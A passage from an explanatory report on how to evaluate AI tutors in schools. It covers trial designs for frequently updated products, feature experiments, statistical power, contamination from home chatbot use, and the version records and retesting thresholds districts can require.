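Neither state will produce the figures researchers need most. New York's attorney general will collect complaints, and in California outsiders will report incidents to the company. An earlier California law requires companies to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. A high number could mean that many users were in distress or that the software was good at detecting distress, and nobody can calculate a rate without the number of users. A district could get better data by writing a contract that requires the company to report every serious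 incident in its schools, along with the number of students and conversations.

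## Running trials on a product that keeps changing

RAND received its grant for the algebra trial in 2007 and published the main results in 2014. The delay did little harm, because Cognitive Tutor worked in much the same way throughout. If researchers had received a grant to test an AI tutor when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, on the same schedule they would publish their main results in 2029.

An AI tutor can change a lot within one school year. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 experiments that Khan Academy ran on Khanmigo in five months. One experiment replaced GPT-4o, the model that wrote Khanmigo's replies, with GPT-4.1. The tutor then gave away the answer before a student's attempt about 97% less often. GPT-4.1 came out in April 2025, so students in the two-year Tennessee trial may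 well have used Khanmigo with both models. Partway through the trial, Khan Academy also changed how the chat opened.

Suppose the version that students use until January teaches them nothing, and its replacement would raise scores by 0.20 SD over a full year. The trial would find a gain of about 0.10 SD, which is neither version's full-year effect. Comparing the months before and after the update wouldn't reliably separate the two effects, because other things change too. For example, Khanmigo's main measures improve around Thanksgiving and Christmas, probably because only motivated students practise during the holidays.

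### Version, feature or way of teaching

How quickly a result goes out of date depends on the question the trial asked:

| Question | What researchers compare | When the answer may stop applying |
|---|---|---|
| Does this version work? | The tutor and ordinary lessons | At the next major update |
| Does this feature work? | The same tutor with and without the feature | When the rest of the product changes enough to alter what the feature does |
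| Does this way of teaching work? | Several products or versions that teach in the same way | When students or schools change |

Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* that models and interfaces change quickly, functions such as feedback more slowly, and the teaching aims behind them more slowly still.

It's hard to predict what a new model will do to a tutor. When Khan Academy switched to a smaller model for sorting students' requests, response times fell and students engaged more actively. But smaller models can also cause problems. In *StudentBench* (2026), which tested AI tutors for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, students disputed about 11% of the answers to quantitative practice problems from GPT-5.4 mini, the highest rate of any model. (Students can be wrong to dispute an answer, so this is not an error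 rate.)

A result about a feature usually stays valid for longer, but it can also go out of date. Khanmigo has a second program that checks the mathematics before the tutor replies, and this program also used to advise the tutor on how to help the student. Khan Academy suspected that newer models no longer needed the advice. It cut the advice back and found that the tutor gave away answers 86% less often, but students also engaged less actively.

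The most durable findings are about teaching. Students who clicked through an older tutor's hints in 2004 learned less than similar classmates, and so did Turkish students who had GPT-4 do their practice problems in 2023. The software had changed almost completely, but in both cases students could skip the work they would have learned from. It takes more than one trial to establish a general result like this, and a district can't use the result to judge whether a particular product prevents the problem. Accelerate cites a warning from the reviewer EdReports that evidence for an established product rarely applies to AI features added later.

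### One tutor with two orders of problems

If the company updates the underlying model during a feature trial, both groups get the update, so the comparison stays fair even if the size of the effect changes.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test the order of practice problems. In 2025, 1,047 students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month Python programming course. They all had the same recorded lectures and GPT-4o tutor. Half, chosen at random, worked through each module's problems from easy to hard, while software chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half.

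Bayesian knowledge tracing, the older method, would have worked badly here. Beginners rarely write a correct program on the first try, and these students could resubmit until they succeeded, so right and wrong answers were weak evidence of what they knew. Chung and colleagues instead had a language model count each student's serious attempts, ignoring those that only fixed a typing error or changed the layout.

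The software used these counts to estimate how many attempts a student needed at first, how few the student might eventually need, and how fast the number was falling. Suppose a student starts out needing five attempts on a standard problem and could eventually need only two. The software was designed to introduce medium problems once the student had closed 40% of that gap (3.8 attempts), hard ones at 60% (3.2 attempts) and very hard ones at 80% (2.6 attempts).

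Students then took a final exam on paper, without devices. Those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 SD higher (95% interval: 0.02 to 0.28). Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but the adaptive group spent more time on them and had more productive conversations with the tutor. Chung and colleagues think this greater engagement explains the gain. That is plausible, but they did not randomise how much time students spent on the problems.

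The main analysis covers 770 students and leaves out more than a quarter of those who enrolled, including dropouts and students suspected of cheating, although losses were similar in the two groups. The Hechinger Report also notes that the course was optional and that many of the students were highly motivated. Beginners gained 0.22 SD and students with some Python experience gained only 0.01 SD, but a rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that chance could explain the difference.

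Because everyone had the tutor, the trial can't show whether the tutor helped. The researchers also randomised the tutor's instructions. All versions barred direct answers but differed in teaching style, and these differences had no detectable effect on exam scores. This suggests that a company probably doesn't need a new trial every time it rewords a prompt.

### An AI tutor with and without a mastery rule

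For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built their own practice software and used it for one 50-minute lesson in March 2026 with almost 7,000 middle school students in Tennessee. They tested two features at once by randomising the AI tutor separately from the rule that students needed three correct answers in a row to move on, so every student contributes to the estimated effect of each.

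On its own, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share of students who got three in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points, but a week later students with the rule did no better on a short test than students without it. A company that counted three correct answers in a row as mastery would have reported a big success.

The AI tutor seemed to help slightly when students also had the rule. On the test question that matched the first exercise, 40.2% of students with both answered correctly, compared with 37.0% of those with only the rule. Walker and colleagues call this gain significant, but the p-value in the August 2026 paper is .065, which implies a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. Without the rule, the tutor's effect on learning was close to zero. The estimated difference between the tutor's effects with and without the rule is also imprecise, so the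 trial suggests, but does not establish, that the tutor needs such a rule to work.

It might, because a student who can move on after a mistake has little reason to read an explanation, while one who needs three correct answers still has to solve the next problem. After a mistake, students with both the rule and the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right than those with only the rule. But they took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer, which left less time for the second, harder exercise.

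The product changed even during this one-week experiment. Heavy use slowed the website early in the week, and the team fixed the problem a few days later. After mistakes, the tutor helped students more on Thursday and Friday than on Tuesday and Wednesday. The researchers could check this because they had recorded the dates and had students with and without the tutor on each day.

### Short trials that researchers can repeat

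Harrison and colleagues propose repeating small randomised trials, run by teachers in their own classes, to keep up with product updates. They tried one round with Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, the courses that students in England take before exams at about 16. Three trials ran at the same time, in biology, chemistry and physics. For four weeks, students spent about 30 minutes a week either on Medly or on revision of their own choice.

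The Medly students finished 0.33 SD ahead (95% interval: 0.18 to 0.48), but the gain on a real exam would probably be smaller. The test had only five questions on the topic students had been revising. AI marked the answers, and class teachers, who probably knew which students had used Medly, could change the marks. Of the 929 students who took the first test, 285 did not take the last one, and the dropout rate was higher in the comparison group (33% against 28%). Medly also paid for the evaluation. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary and want to see it repeated.

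Repeating the trial would make the estimate of the average effect more precise. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.077 SD, and averaging four such trials would halve it. But detecting whether an update had helped would be much harder. The standard error for the difference between two trials is √2 × 0.077, or about 0.11 SD, so the smallest difference they could reliably detect is about 0.30 SD. An update would have to almost double Medly's effect or almost eliminate it to produce a difference that large. Repetition also can't remove a bias that every trial shares, such as marks from teachers who know which students used the product.

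The second Eedi trial is longer and more demanding. Eedi's *Launched* describes 1,525 students in ten UK secondary schools, who used the mathematics platform for 12 weeks in spring 2026. Students stayed in one of four groups, which differed in what happened after a wrong answer. The plan in *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) was for a slightly smaller trial:

| Help after a wrong answer | Planned students |
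|---|---|
| Prerecorded explanations and practice | 225 |
| AI tutor that receives the question and the likely mistake | 375 |
| The same AI tutor, which also receives the student's history | 375 |
| Human tutor without AI | 225 |

As in the first Eedi trial, human tutors check every message from the AI. Comparing the two AI groups with each other tests one feature, the student's history, and comparing them with the first group tests the supervised tutor as a whole. The main outcome is an independent standardised test, and the researchers also planned to ask about motivation and confidence.

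Eedi promised results for summer 2026, but they do not appear to be public yet. With the planned sample size, the trial had only a 59% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 SD between the two AI groups, compared with 99% for a difference of 0.20 SD.

### Experiments inside the product

Companies can test changes faster still by comparing versions inside their own product. Most of Khan Academy's experiments last one or two weeks and randomise conversations rather than students. The main measure for exercises is how often students, after using Khanmigo, get the next question right without help. Over the five months, small improvements added up to a 10% rise in this measure.

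These experiments are useful for choosing between two prompts, but they can't show how much a student learns in a year. The same student may get the old version on Monday and the new one on Tuesday, so any lasting benefit or harm affects the results for both versions. The measure also counts only students who try another question without help. If a new version encourages weaker students to keep going, the share of correct answers could fall even though the tutor has improved.

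Students also adapt. Khan Academy has repeatedly made it harder to get answers out of Khanmigo, but students soon found new ways, and some of each improvement disappeared. A two-week experiment may end before that happens.

If 40 changes had no effect, on average two would still produce a significant result on any one measure. Udeshi and colleagues also list a 3.37% rise in correct next answers as significant, but its margin of error is 3.79%, so the interval includes zero.

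### What a trial loses when it lasts only weeks

Suppose a tutor raises scores on a broad mathematics test by 0.10 SD over a 36-week school year, with the gain building evenly. After four weeks, the gain would be about 0.011 SD. If researchers randomise individual students and earlier scores explain half the variation, they would need about 1,600 students for an 80% chance of detecting the full-year gain, and about 127,000 for the same chance of detecting the four-week gain.

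Short trials such as the Medly trial avoid this by testing only the topic students have just practised, but they don't show how much students will know at the end of the year. Results can build up over time. Eedi (2025) reported about two months of additional progress in 2023–24, and Eedi later reported about four months after two years, in what seems to be the same trial of its platform.

A delayed test in June would show whether a gain from four weeks of use in autumn had lasted, but not what a whole year of use would do.

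Harms that build up slowly are the hardest to detect. If a tutor lowers motivation at a steady rate, by 0.09 SD over the school year, the loss after four weeks is 0.01 SD. A large enough four-week trial could then correctly conclude that the loss was smaller than a safety margin of 0.05 SD, even though the loss would exceed that margin by the summer. Adding more students doesn't help, because most of the harm has not happened yet.

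Some trials have to last a year, even if the product changes during that time. A district usually buys a subscription that includes the updates, and a year-long trial measures the effect of that subscription. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes such a trial of Eedi with about 5,900 students in the 2026–27 school year. Researchers can run experiments on individual features within a long trial, as long as they keep the main comparison group separate.

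### When comparison students use a chatbot at home

Students in the comparison group may also change how they use AI during a trial. Suppose an AI tutor raises scores by 0.20 SD compared with no AI, and 40% of the comparison students get the same benefit from a chatbot at home. The comparison group's average rises by 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.08 SD, so the measured gain is only 0.12 SD. Researchers need almost three times as many students to detect a gain of 0.12 SD as reliably as one of 0.20 SD.

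Both numbers are correct, but they measure different effects. A district whose students already use chatbots should expect a gain of 0.12 SD from buying the tutor. The 0.20 SD figure is the effect of AI tutoring compared with no AI. The treatment-on-the-treated formula recovers it (0.12 ÷ 0.60), but only if the chatbot at home is as good as the tutor.

Home use can distort estimates of harm even more, and can make a harmful tutor look beneficial. In these examples, 40% of the comparison students use a chatbot at home and the students with the tutor do not:

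| True effect of the tutor | True effect of the home chatbot on its users | What the trial finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 0.20 SD | 0.12 SD |
| −0.20 SD | −0.20 SD | −0.12 SD |
| −0.05 SD | −0.20 SD | 0.03 SD |

In the last row, the tutor does some harm but replaces something worse, so the district's students are slightly better off with it. It would still be wrong to tell parents that the tutor is harmless, because it would lower scores in a school where few children use chatbots. If students with the tutor keep using chatbots at home as much as the others do, the effects of home use roughly cancel out and the trial comes closer to measuring the tutor's own effect.

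Researchers therefore need to measure AI use in both groups, which is difficult even under controlled conditions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which an estimated 13% of the comparison group used AI anyway. The researchers found direct evidence for 6% and inferred the rest from sudden jumps in the length of people's answers. In the other group, 84% used the AI on offer, so the groups' usage differed by 71 percentage points, and a true effect of 0.20 SD would have appeared as about 0.14 SD.

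Contractor and Reyes had two proctors in each computer lab watch for banned AI use, and asked students in an exit survey which AI tools they had used. Only the survey would work for AI use at home. A trial can also make existing chatbot use part of the comparison from the start. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the AI in the test courses had to offer more than students' everyday AI use, such as a homework assistant built on the course materials. Simply allowing ChatGPT for homework did not count.

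### What to record and when to test again

Harrison and colleagues call for enough version information to link each result to the product students used. For every change, the company should record the date and time, the exact model version, the full system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation), and which students got the change. Recording the model version only as "GPT-4" would be too vague. If the company considers its prompt a trade secret, it could give the research team a copy under a confidentiality agreement.

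The company and the researchers should also agree in advance on which changes require new tests:

| Change | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Minor correction | A typing error in a problem | Record it |
| New model or substantially new prompt | GPT-4.1 replaces GPT-4o | Rerun saved conversations and safety simulations before release |
| New rule about help | Students can see the solution before trying | Run a new randomised trial with an unassisted test |
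| New kind of conversation | The tutor starts to discuss personal problems | Repeat the safety tests and measure social and emotional harms |

A district can use saved conversations to set a numerical threshold for requiring a new trial. For example, if the old version gives away the answer in 5% of 300 difficult conversations, the district could require a new trial when the updated version does so in more than 10%, because chance alone would rarely produce such a large rise. With only 63 conversations, the size of one of Khan Academy's test sets, chance would produce it about one time in ten. These checks cover only the tutor's next reply, so they can't show how students will respond to the new version. The district might therefore also require a new trial after a fixed period, such as two years, even if no single update has crossed the threshold.

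When a major update arrives mid-trial, the company can give it to a randomly chosen half of the tutor schools first and to the rest a term later. Researchers can then compare the old and new versions over the same months, although with half the schools in each group they will detect only large differences. The company should send corrections to dangerous behaviour to every school at once and record the date.
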